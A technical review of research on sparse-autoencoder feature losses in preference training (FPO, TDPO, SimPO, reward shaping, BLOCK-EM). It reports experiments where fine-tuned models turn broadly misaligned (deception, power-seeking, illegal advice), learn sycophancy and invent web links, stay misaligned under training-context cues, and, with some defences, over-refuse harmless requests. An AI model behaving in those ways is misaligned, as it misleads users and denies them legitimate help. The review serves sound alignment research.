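A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that adds an SAE feature loss outside the DPO loss. The closest match is GANPO, introduced in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its loss has the outside form, a preference loss plus λ times a divergence between the trained model and the reference model, but it measures the divergence on whole activation vectors from the last layer. Two small networks learn to distinguish the trained model's vectors from the reference model's, one on preferred answers and one on rejected answers, while the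 language model learns to make its vectors hard to distinguish. This keeps the overall distribution of vectors similar without requiring each vector to stay the same. Jiang and colleagues report consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers. They call GANPO the first latent-space regularisation for preference optimisation of language models, although FPO had constrained SAE features more than a year earlier.

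Other work combines SAEs and preference data without a feature loss. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from SAE features and uses it to filter the answers that DPO trains on. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trains an adapter that steers the features of a frozen SAE, and *DSPA* (2026) steers features at run time according to the prompt.

### What FPO takes from SimPO and TDPO

FPO combines parts of two DPO variants. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and drops the reference model:

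L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y and γ is a fixed margin that the preferred answer has to exceed. The average matters because every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so a long answer starts at a disadvantage when the score is a sum. Meng and colleagues also wanted the training score to match what the model does when it writes. DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, and after DPO training only about half of their training pairs had a preferred answer with the higher average log-probability.

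Yin and colleagues argue that training without a reference model is unstable. Meng and colleagues disagree, and report that a small learning rate and varied data kept their models close to the starting point even without a reference model.

TDPO, from Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, goes the other way and strengthens the tie to the reference model. In an experiment with film reviews, they found that DPO moved the model away from the reference much faster on rejected answers than on preferred ones. They measured this drift as

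D(y) = sum over tokens t of KL(π_ref,t ‖ π_t)

where π_t is the distribution over possible next tokens at position t. If the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, that position adds 0.51 to the drift.

The drift enters the loss because Zeng and colleagues repeat the DPO derivation token by token. Each position then has its own Z, which depends on the text so far, and two different answers no longer share it. Once they have eliminated the Zs, each answer's reward contains an extra βD(y), and the loss becomes

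L_TDPO1 = −log σ(m − δ), with δ = βD(y_l) − βD(y_w)

This penalises drift on the rejected answer, but it also rewards drift on the preferred one, since a larger D(y_w) makes δ smaller. A second version, TDPO2, removes that incentive:

δ = α [βD(y_l) − sg(βD(y_w))]

α sets the strength of the constraint. The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the value of D(y_w) in the loss but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so training does not increase D(y_w) to reduce the loss.

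### The FPO loss, step by step

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization Using Sparse Feature-Level Constraints*, the first version of their FPO paper, begin by separating the reference model's part of the DPO margin from the trained model's:

m = β[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − β[log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)]

In the earlier example, the first part is 0.1 × (−49 + 51) = 0.2 and the second is 0.1 × (−50 + 48) = −0.2, which again gives a margin of 0.40. The second part never changes during training. DPO can therefore be read as SimPO with summed log-probabilities and a separate γ for each pair, and all four methods fit the pattern −log σ(u − γ − δ):

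| Method | Score difference u | Margin γ | Constraint δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Summed log-probabilities | From the reference model | None |
| SimPO | Average log-probabilities | One fixed number | None |
| TDPO | Summed log-probabilities | From the reference model | Token-level KL divergence |
| FPO | Average log-probabilities | From the reference model, also averaged | Squared feature differences |

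FPO keeps SimPO's averages but computes γ from the reference model:

γ_ref = (β/|y_w|) log π_ref(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π_ref(y_l)

The developer runs the reference model once over the training pairs and stores one number for each. DPO also allows this, but the reference probabilities needed to compute TDPO's drift are too numerous to store. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so for an answer of 1,024 tokens, the drift compares two tables of about 262 million probabilities each. Each table has about a tenth as many numbers as Gemma-2-2B has weights. TDPO therefore keeps the reference model running throughout training.

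FPO replaces this drift with a much smaller calculation on SAE features. At one layer, it pools each feature's activation over all tokens of the answer to get a single value A_i(y). It then takes the k features with the largest activations in the trained model and the k largest in the reference model. With I as the combined set, the feature drift is

D_F(y) = (1/k) × sum over i in I of (A_i(y) − A_i,ref(y))²

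As an example with k = 2, three features have pooled activations of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2 in the reference model and 2.0, 0.4 and 1.5 in the trained model. The top two are features 1 and 2 in the reference model and features 1 and 3 in the trained model, so the drift includes all three. It is (1.0 + 0.36 + 1.69)/2, or about 1.5.

Yin and colleagues put this drift into TDPO2's constraint, which completes the loss:

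L_FPO = −log σ(u − γ_ref − δ), with δ = α [βD_F(y_l) − sg(βD_F(y_w))]

They estimate the storage at k activations per answer. For 60,000 pairs and k = 50, this comes to 6 million numbers, or 24 megabytes at four bytes each, plus the feature indices. The reference model no longer takes up memory during training, and they measured about 17 per cent less memory use than with TDPO2. However, a cache of exactly k activations can leave out values needed to compute the drift. In the example, feature 3 was not among the reference model's top two, so its value of 0.2 would be missing. Treating it as zero would raise the drift from about 1.5 to 1.8. Storing some additional features would mostly solve this.

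The pooling is a more serious ambiguity. Yin and colleagues describe it as an average over tokens, but their formula is a sum. If a feature rises by 0.01 at each of 300 tokens, the average rises by 0.01 and contributes 0.0001 when squared, while the sum rises by 3 and contributes 9. A sum therefore constrains long answers far more than short ones, so anyone who reimplements the method has to settle whether to use an average or a sum before copying the published α.

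### Does feature drift stand in for token-level drift?

A reasonable argument for measuring drift inside the model is that a constraint on token probabilities can penalise a harmless change of wording, while one on internal activations might not. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "Hi there" and "Good morning to you", which share no words but mean nearly the same thing, whereas "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else.

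Yin and colleagues also offer a proof that small changes in features imply a small KL divergence. If the SAE rebuilds the final layer's vectors accurately and the changes are small, then at each token

KL(π_ref,t ‖ π_t) ≤ (B²/2) × sum over features of (change in activation)²

where B limits how strongly features can affect the token scores. But the result covers all features at one token, whereas FPO pools the tokens and keeps only the most active features. A feature that rises by 2 at one token and falls by 2 at another leaves the pooled value unchanged, so D_F can be zero while the model's predictions have shifted at both. BLOCK-EM avoids this by comparing the two models token by token. The proof makes FPO's substitute plausible, but only experiments can show how closely it follows the KL divergence in practice.

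### What the gradient holds in place

Write M = u − γ_ref − δ for the full margin. The slope of the loss with respect to M is −σ(−M), and the chain rule gives the slope with respect to a pooled feature on the rejected answer:

∂L/∂A_i(y_l) = σ(−M) × α × β × (2/k) × (A_i(y_l) − A_i,ref(y_l))

The last factor determines the direction, regardless of what the feature represents. Training pushes the feature down if it has risen above its reference level, and up if it has fallen below, as long as it remains active. On the preferred answer, the stop-gradient removes the corresponding gradient, so the constraint doesn't directly restrict the features there, but it can still affect them because both answers pass through the same weights.

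The standard form of FPO therefore limits the kind of drift that Zeng and colleagues saw under DPO, where the model changes too much on text it is learning to avoid, but it cannot remove a concept. Suppose the rejected answers are full of flattery, and a flattery feature has a pooled activation of 2.0 on them in the reference model. FPO's feature term does not push the activation away from 2.0, and if the preference part of the loss lowers it to 1.5, the feature term pushes it back up. The one-sided penalties used with SFT would not do that. Yin and colleagues also ran a variant that targets selected features, which uses the constraint differently.

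### A worked example

Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.40 before the constraint. The scaled drift, βD_F, is 0.6 on the rejected answer and 0.2 on the preferred one, and α is 0.5, the value Yin and colleagues chose. Then

δ = 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.20

M = 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20

The loss is −log σ(0.20) = 0.598, compared with 0.513 without the constraint. The loss's slope with respect to the rejected answer's scaled drift is α σ(−M) = 0.5 × 0.450 = 0.225, so reducing that drift by 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.02. The stop-gradient makes the slope for the preferred answer's drift zero. Without it, that slope would be −0.225, and training would increase the preferred answer's drift.

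The constraint also indirectly raises the weight on the preference part of the loss, from 0.401 to 0.450, by lowering the full margin from 0.40 to 0.20. So when the features drift on the rejected answer, the constraint pulls them back and also strengthens the push to separate the pair by about 12 per cent.

Once the full margin reaches 3, σ(−M) has fallen to 0.047 and the slope on rejected drift is only about 0.024. The constraint has lost nine-tenths of its force, even if the drift is as large as before. For comparison, suppose a developer penalises the same scaled drift outside the preference loss, with λ = 0.225 so that the two versions start out equal:

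| Full margin | Weight on the preference part | Slope on rejected drift, inside | Slope on rejected drift, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.476 | 0.225 |
| 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.225 |

The inside term is strongest on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. It always has half the weight of the preference part, because α is 0.5 and both are multiplied by σ(−M). The outside term's weight relative to the preference part rises with the margin, from half at a margin of 0.2 to nearly five times at a margin of 3.

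How much the fade matters depends on the scale of the margin. In ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires a total shift of 30 in log-probability between the two answers, which is only 0.1 per token over 300 tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that take both images and text, puts the remaining weight between 0.01 and 0.2 for rejected answers that the model already finds fairly unlikely. But FPO averages over tokens, and Yin and colleagues report using β = 0.1 there too, so a margin of 3 before the constraint would require an unrealistic shift of 30 per token. If the formula and the settings are both correct as printed, σ(−M) should stay near 0.5 for most pairs, and the fade would have had little effect in FPO's experiments, unless the feature drift itself is very large.

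### Which placement for which purpose?

Placing the term inside makes sense for stabilising training. A pair needs less constraint once it no longer changes the model, and the fixed ratio keeps the meaning of α the same throughout training. However, other pairs could still cause drift on an answer whose own constraint has faded. An outside term would continue to limit that drift, but it could also undo some of what the model has learned from pairs it separates well.

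A developer who wants to suppress a feature such as flattery wants less of it even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but a penalty inside the log-sigmoid would weaken on those pairs. It would also let the model offset more flattery with a larger difference in log-probability, because the loss depends only on m − δ, which stays the same when both rise by the same amount. A penalty added outside the log-sigmoid limits this trade. At a margin of 3, the remaining preference loss is 0.049, so separating the answers further could not offset an increase of more than 0.049 in the weighted feature loss. An outside term can also use text that has no preference pairs, such as a corpus on the topic to be suppressed.

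These arguments favour placing the feature term outside the DPO loss for suppression, with a one-sided penalty like SASFT's or BLOCK-EM's. They are based only on the gradients, because no experiment has compared the two placements with the same features and data. The developer would also have to tune λ for the end of training, since a value that seems modest at the first step can let the feature term dominate once the preference loss has shrunk.

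A flattery feature may be active on a rejected answer simply because the model is reading flattery, so penalising the feature there could teach the model to stop recognising flattery. Applying the penalty to preferred answers avoids much of this problem, just as SASFT penalises Chinese features only on text in other languages. But if the preferred answers contain almost no flattery, the feature will usually be inactive, and the penalty will have little effect unless it uses pre-activations, as SASFT's does.

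## What have preference-training experiments with features found?

FPO performed about as well as other preference methods and used less memory than the most similar one. Behaviour changed more in work that used a model's internal activity to inspect preference data and then adjusted the weight of each pair.

### FPO against its rivals

Yin and colleagues started from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which had no chat training. They fine-tuned both on ordinary conversations, then trained a copy of each with each preference method for one pass over UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers to 805 questions from AlpacaEval 2 and 500 harder technical questions from Arena-Hard. These are the percentages of comparisons that FPO won, where 50 means no difference. The corrected figures adjust for the judge's tendency to favour longer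 answers.

| FPO against | 2B, AlpacaEval | 2B, corrected | 2B, Arena-Hard | 9B, AlpacaEval | 9B, corrected | 9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.1 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| TDPO1 | 54.4 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| TDPO2 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 51.0 |

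The paper's abstract claims an improvement of more than 5 points, but the only result that matches this is the 55.1 per cent against the SFT model, which had no preference training.

If two models were equally good and each question were an independent win or loss, the AlpacaEval win rate would usually fall between 46.5 and 53.5 per cent. Against the other preference methods, only FPO's win rates of 54.4 and 54.0 per cent on the 2B model fall outside that range. Both drop below 52 per cent after the length correction, so much of FPO's advantage in those two comparisons probably came from longer answers.

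FPO's lead over its starting point was also small, especially on the 9B model. Preference training seems to have changed these models only slightly, so the methods had little room to differ. Yin and colleagues suggest that FPO gained less on the 9B model because an SAE of the same width separates a larger model's features less thoroughly. They did not test this with a wider SAE.

They also measured how often each trained 2B model gave the preferred answer in a training pair the higher probability, and how varied its output was (its entropy):

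| Method | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9 | 1.66 |
| TDPO1 | 63.2 | 1.65 |
| TDPO2 | 64.2 | 1.68 |
| SimPO | 63.4 | 1.64 |
| FPO | 64.1 | 1.68 |

The best argument for FPO is that it performs about as well as TDPO2 while using less memory. Its lead over DPO is harder to interpret because FPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens, which alone might explain the difference.

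The match with TDPO2 fits another check, in which Yin and colleagues compared feature drift with KL divergence on 32 sets of responses. For each measure, they calculated the gap between rejected and preferred answers. Methods with a smaller gap on one measure also had a smaller gap on the other. This is encouraging, but comparing a few methods doesn't show that the two measures agree on individual answers.

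In tests of FPO's settings on the 2B model, the constraint worked best near the last layer. The researchers think this is because later layers get no gradient from a constraint placed early in the model. A larger α constrained the features more but limited what the model learned from the preferences, and 0.5 gave the best balance. The stop-gradient also helped, as it had in TDPO2.

### Can FPO control a single ability?

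Yin and colleagues make a bolder claim as well, that FPO can regulate one ability and leave the others alone. For each domain they picked the 50 features most closely tied to it by their activations on single tokens, then checked the features' average activations on whole datasets. They trained Gemma-2-2B with the constraint switched on for some of these features, at a learning rate 40 times that of the main experiments. The changes were dramatic:

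| Constrained features | Measure | Without constraint (%) | With constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Answers in French | 80 | 3 |
| JSON | Correct JSON format when asked for | 46 | 4 |
| Safety | Attacks that succeed | 30 | 80 |
| Harmfulness | Attacks that succeed | 30 | 5 |
| Positive sentiment | Positive outputs | 65 | 5 |
| Negative sentiment | Positive outputs | 65 | 93 |

(JSON is a standard format for structured data.)

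These results are puzzling because FPO's published feature term penalises movement away from the reference model in either direction. If the reference model can write French, holding its French features steady should preserve that ability. The term would reduce French only if the reference model rarely wrote it and the term stopped training from increasing it. The main text does not report how often the reference model answered in French.

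The safety results are even harder to explain this way. Holding one set of features near the reference model raised the attack success rate to 80 per cent, while holding another set near the same model lowered it to 5 per cent. Both could happen if training strengthened the safety and harmfulness features together, so that blocking one set let the other dominate. The sentiment results would require the same coincidence. A simpler explanation is that the experiment pushed the chosen features towards zero, which would make it a suppression method like SASFT or CRISP rather than FPO as defined by the published formula.

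The description of the experiment doesn't establish whether the constraint held the chosen features steady or suppressed them. Yin and colleagues say that they set β to 1 on those features and to 0 otherwise, but their loss has a single β, which scales the log-probabilities and the feature drift together. Perhaps β here means a separate weight for each feature. The feature activations before and after training would show which effect the constraint had, but the main text doesn't give them.

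There is also little evidence that the other abilities survived. With French constrained, the model answered in German 45 per cent of the time and in Italian 50 per cent, which the researchers describe as less affected. The main text doesn't give the unconstrained rates for those languages, so a reader can't tell how far they fell. With the JSON feature constrained, accuracy was 73 per cent for capitalising text and 55 per cent for highlighting it, again with no baseline in the main text. The experiment suggests that features can have a strong effect during preference training, but anyone reproducing it would have to guess at the loss.

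### What an adapter learned to change

In FPO, the developer or a ranking rule decides which features the loss acts on. *The Anatomy of Alignment* leaves that decision to training. Its method, FSRL (Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning), freezes both the language model and the SAE and trains a small adapter at one layer. The adapter reads the activation vector x and computes a score z_i for each feature, which it turns into a steering amount

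v_i = sign(z_i) × ReLU(|z_i| − τ_i)

where τ_i is a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.8 raises the feature by 0.3, a score of −0.8 lowers it by 0.3, and a score of 0.2 leaves it alone. The SAE's decoder converts these amounts into a vector that is added to x.

The training loss is the SimPO loss plus a penalty on the total size of v, which keeps most steering amounts at zero. *The Anatomy of Alignment* presents FSRL mainly as a way to study preference training, because the adapter changes only labeled features.

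On UltraFeedback, the adapter lowered the preference loss of the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B from 6.99 to 2.58, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 2.19. On the 9B model, the adapter lowered the loss from 6.09 to 2.46, below the 2.74 of a fully fine-tuned model that SimPO's developers had released.

But the adapted models lost coherence, and their scores on grade-school mathematics fell from 53 to 7 per cent for the 2B model and from 76 to zero for the 9B model. The researchers suspect that the SAE features useful for satisfying the preferences are entangled with those needed for mathematics. The score of zero might also mean that the answers had become too garbled to mark. Full fine-tuning did similar damage to the 2B model but none to the 9B model. Steering features from preference data doesn't have to be so destructive. *DSPA*, the run-time method, reports higher scores on MT-Bench,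 a test of conversation, for models of similar size.

To see what the adapter had learned, the researchers sorted features by their automatically written labels. Alignment features concerned topics such as ethics, safety and honesty, while style features concerned punctuation, lists and other formatting. Style features made up 19 per cent of the active features in the unmodified 2B model, but about 50 per cent of the features the adapter steered. For the 9B model, the figures were 12 and 42 per cent. In both models, the share of alignment features was about half as large among the steered features as among the active ones.

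Frequent use doesn't prove that a feature mattered, so the researchers behind *The Anatomy of Alignment* switched off the steering of each group in turn and measured how much the preference loss rose:

| Steering switched off | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style features undid 58 per cent of the adapter's improvement, while switching off the alignment features undid 1 per cent. Removing the style steering also restored some of the text's coherence. For this model, then, good formatting was a large part of what the preference data rewarded.

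The evidence is weaker for the 9B model. Style accounted for 21 per cent of the improvement, and 55 per cent of the improvement remained with both groups switched off, so most of what the adapter learned falls outside either category. The categories are also approximate, because the automatic sorting agreed only moderately to well with human judgement. The ratings in this version of UltraFeedback came from a reward model, so the preference for lists and bold type may come from that model rather than from people.

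### Reading the preference data before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to predict, before training, whether preference data will teach a model unintended behavior. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined Dolci, an open preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs from the Allen Institute for AI.

Their SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has about 65,000 features. To get round feature splitting, they grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. For preference pair i and cluster C they compute

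u(i, C) = average over features g in C of [on(g, y_w) − on(g, y_l)]

where on(g, y) is 1 if feature g is active on more than 1 per cent of the tokens in answer y, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features. If six of them are on only in the rejected answer and one is on only in the preferred answer, u is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5, so this pair rewards not refusing.

Bhalla and colleagues also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by subject and compared the average u inside each group with the average elsewhere. The comparison is needed because preferred answers may generally be longer and turn on more features of every kind. To keep the test from being circular, they formed the groups from the features active in either answer, regardless of which was preferred.

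They then ran DPO and compared the predictions with the model's answers before and after training. Predictions for the dataset as a whole explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the clusters changed, and predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58 per cent. They took the prompts from Dolci and measured the changes with the same SAE, so the figures may be lower on unfamiliar prompts, but they are still high for predictions made before training.

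The audit also found faults that nobody had planted. In many pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. In some physics pairs, the preferred answer opened by praising the user's insight, while the rejected one went straight to the explanation. Other pairs taught the model to add web links on sensitive subjects, and the links were almost always invented. Across 100 test prompts, the number of such links rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after.

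### Changing how much a pair counts

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of keeping a model from learning these lessons. A developer can delete the offending pairs or tokens, or ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model has less reason to adopt it everywhere. Another option is to steer the activations during training. The most successful option overall was reward shaping, which adds an offset to the DPO margin:

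L = −log σ(m − c [s(y_w) − s(y_l)])

Here the score s(y) measures how strongly an answer y shows some behaviour. A positive c promotes the behaviour and a negative c suppresses it. The score can come from an SAE feature, a linear probe, or a direction found by averaging activations. *SparseRM*, which is meant for cases where few annotated preferences are available, also takes its scores from SAE features.

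In the experiments on refusal, the team computed every score once, from the frozen SFT model, before DPO began. The offset for each pair was therefore fixed, like the length term in R-DPO, and training could not change it by altering the activations that a detector takes as input.

If c is 1 and the two answers in a pair differ by 2 in their refusal scores, the offset changes the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.88 when the preferred answer refuses, and to 0.12 when it complies. With c at 5, the highest value in the experiments, these weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. The offset then nearly deletes the pairs that reward compliance and keeps the others at almost full weight until their margin approaches 10, long after their weight would have faded in ordinary DPO. This is why an offset can strengthen refusal more than deleting bad pairs does.

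The team compared the offset with deleting the worst 5 per cent of pairs. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful responses on safety tests, then the percentage of harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO, pairs deleted | DPO with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
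| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Ordinary DPO made all four models less safe, including the 70B one, which was trained on a different preference dataset. With the offset, the models became safer than they were before DPO, and their general accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO's. The consistent pattern is more valuable because these are some of the largest models in any experiment of this type.

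Bhalla and colleagues also say that reward shaping most consistently combines more refusals of harmful requests with few refusals of harmless ones. Their table supports only the claim about harmful requests. In every model, the offset led to more refusals of harmless requests than deletion did, and in three of the four it left the model less willing to answer them than before DPO. Only the 32B model kept nearly all of its helpfulness. A developer who wants both safety and helpfulness might reasonably prefer deletion or a smaller c.

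Steering during training had mixed results. The team first pushed activations away from refusal while the model trained on preferred answers, so that it would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse to compensate. In the 70B model, this lowered harmful responses only from 19.7 to 17.9 per cent. It also made the refusal direction less effective for later steering, as though the model had partly learned to bypass it. When the team instead pushed activations towards refusal on the rejected answers, harmful responses fell to 8.8 per cent, and the model still answered 98.8 per cent of harmless requests.

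### How SAE features compared with other scores

The refusal scores came from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, without an SAE. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAE features directly with probes and average directions in an experiment on formatting, which a simple text search can count. DPO on Dolci makes Llama-3.1-8B use more bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The team tried to reduce these one at a time, using scores from each of the three tools.

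Reward shaping and deleting individual tokens worked best, usually with little loss of accuracy, though the results depended heavily on the scoring tool. Many interventions also reduced formatting habits they did not target. For instance, a probe trained to find bold type behaved more like a detector of decorated text in general. SAE features caused less of this spillover but also reduced formatting less overall.

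The team attributes this to feature splitting. An SAE may have separate features for bold type in different contexts, but the team used only one feature for each habit, so the intervention was precise but incomplete. SASFT and BLOCK-EM both worked better with several features than with one. An obvious next test would be to use a cluster of features for each habit, since the audit already used clusters.

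### What reweighting cannot teach

The narrower faults from the audit were much harder to remove. The best intervention reduced each of them on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. Deleting pairs whose preferred answers contained web addresses reduced the number of invented links from 412 to 354, still far above the original 37. Offsets with weights from 0.5 to 2 left between 403 and 429 invented links. After DPO, the model could name the benchmark that a question came from 25 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. An offset lowered this to 23 per cent, but with the relevant cluster of pairs deleted it was 28 per cent.

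Flattery in general barely changed either. The SFT model was already sycophantic, and a stronger offset only returned the DPO model to about that level before accuracy began to fall. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside physics and conclude that the data held too little signal. The formula is consistent with this, since a fixed offset can only reweight preferences already in the data, and it has nothing to reweight if no pairs contrast flattery with frankness. A feature loss computed from the model's current activations does not have this limit because its gradient acts directly on the features, but it does need text on which the flattery features are active.

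When the data contain a clear contrast, the offset can promote a trait as well as suppress one. The team rewarded playfulness across the whole dataset, and a judge model rated, from 0 to 4, how much more playful the answers were than those from ordinary DPO. As the offset's weight increased, the rating rose steadily to a fairly high level and general ability fell roughly linearly. The same method also made the model's creative writing more poetic.

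This is the closest preference training has come to testing whether features can be promoted, and it went better than SASFT's attempt to promote a language. But the playfulness score, like the refusal score, was a projection onto an average direction. SAE features might not do as well, since they reduced formatting only a little when used one at a time.

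## Does the effect carry over to new tasks, prompts and models?

A feature loss that works in one experiment can fail when the setting changes. The test prompts may differ from those used to choose the target features, or the fine-tuning task or model may be new. A developer may also want to suppress a different behaviour or train with a loss other than cross-entropy. BLOCK-EM provides most of the evidence on prompts and tasks, and some on models. The little evidence on other behaviours and losses comes from related methods.

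### The main BLOCK-EM experiment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, using LoRA adapters of rank 16. They made one pass over the data in batches of 64, or about 92 weight updates. They used steering tests on 44 prompts to choose 20 target features at layer 20, and applied the feature loss to those features. They measured misalignment on 29 other prompts covering creative writing, provocation, two kinds of deception, power-seeking and illegal recommendations.

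Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, judged every answer. Each judge either labelled an answer as a refusal, incoherent, absurd or off-topic, or graded it on the severity scale used for feature selection. The incoherence rate includes absurd and off-topic answers. All figures are averages over the two judges, and those for the main experiment are also averages over three training runs.

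Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers. After plain SFT, 40 per cent of its answers were misaligned. With a λ of 1,000, the misalignment rate was 21 per cent and incoherence hardly changed. With a λ of 100,000, the misalignment rate was 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were incoherent.

Incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned under this scheme, so they could explain part of the fall in misaligned answers. They cannot explain most of it, because even at a λ of 100,000 only about 15 per cent of answers are either misaligned or incoherent. Refusals also stayed rare, so they do not explain the fall either.

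The model also has to learn its narrow task, giving bad financial advice. It still gave bad advice on held-out financial questions over a wide range of λ. This is a demanding test because the behaviour to keep is so similar to the behaviour to prevent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the procedure, including the search for features, with bad health advice and got the same pattern.

### Prompts that played no part in choosing the features

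Most of the effect carries over to prompts that had no role in selecting the features. The 20 features were chosen for their effect on answers to the 44 selection prompts, so a good result on those prompts alone would be weak evidence that the effect generalizes. Misalignment fell in much the same way on the 29 test prompts, although at high values of λ the suppression was somewhat stronger on the selection prompts.

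The test prompts are not very different from the selection prompts, though. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took them from the same project as the selection prompts and from the original study by Betley and colleagues. There are also only 29 of them, so each counts for 3.4 percentage points, and the rate of 21 per cent could easily have been several points higher or lower with a different set.

Using model judges adds some uncertainty. The Qwen judge also graded the answers during feature selection, so the selection may have favoured features that suit its standards. The Llama judge was not used in selection, so averaging the two judges' scores reduces any such bias. The paper reports no comparison with human graders.

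Misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. BLOCK-EM's drop from 40 to 2.8 per cent is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

A single overall rate also doesn't show which behaviours changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that scores kinds of misalignment separately, found models with similar overall rates but markedly different patterns of behaviour. It also found models with low overall rates that had still shifted substantially on individual behaviours. BLOCK-EM might, for example, remove nearly all the illegal recommendations but leave some of the deception. The experiment had about five test prompts for each kind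 of behaviour, so it could detect only large differences of this sort.

The most worrying gap concerns prompts that resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three other defences, including later training on harmless data and training prompts that present the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three can make a model look safe on standard questions, but models again gave broadly misaligned answers when the questions included cues from the training context.

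BLOCK-EM could plausibly have the same weakness, because it deliberately trains the model to give bad advice about money and behave well otherwise. Many real questions are only partly about money. For example, whether to hide a debt from a spouse is also a question about honesty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not specifically test such questions, so it isn't clear how far the bad behaviour extends beyond the training topic.

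### Features found on one task and used on another

A developer rarely knows in advance which bad data will turn up in fine-tuning, so features that protect against only one kind would be of limited use. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore reused the 20 features they had found with financial advice when training on six other kinds of data. Five were bad advice about health, careers, law, education and cars, and the sixth was examples of code with security holes.

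Misalignment fell in every domain. At a λ of 13,000, the average reduction was 93 per cent relative to plain SFT in the same domain. The incoherence rate rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14 per cent in relative terms. For example, a model that gave the intended bad advice on 90 per cent of held-out questions would instead give it on about 86 per cent.

Each of these figures averages two training runs per domain. The λ of 13,000 comes from a series of values scored on the same 29 test prompts, which may make the result slightly optimistic. But the reduction was between about 90 and 95 per cent across the higher values in the series, so it doesn't depend on one particular λ. In the other direction, features found on health advice also reduced misalignment in financial training.

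One explanation is that different kinds of bad advice strengthen the same harmful features. Using SAEs, Minegishi (2026) found that features tied to misalignment-inducing data were closer in direction to features tied to harmful behaviour than features from harmless data were. This held for health, career and legal advice. Removing the training examples closest to the toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5 per cent, far more than removing examples at random.

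The paper on a pre-existing persona subspace also found activation directions that were partly shared across domains, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In each of four domains, including code, the model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped by 0.51 on average between domains, on a scale where 1 means full overlap and random directions would give 0.0008.

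Other experiments found much less in common. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on four kinds of bad data. For each kind, they subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers to get a direction. They then rescaled the activation space before comparing the four directions, so that they would not look alike merely because all activations vary strongly along certain directions.

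| Source of the two directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, different random seeds | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 |
| Financial advice and extreme sports | 0.04 |

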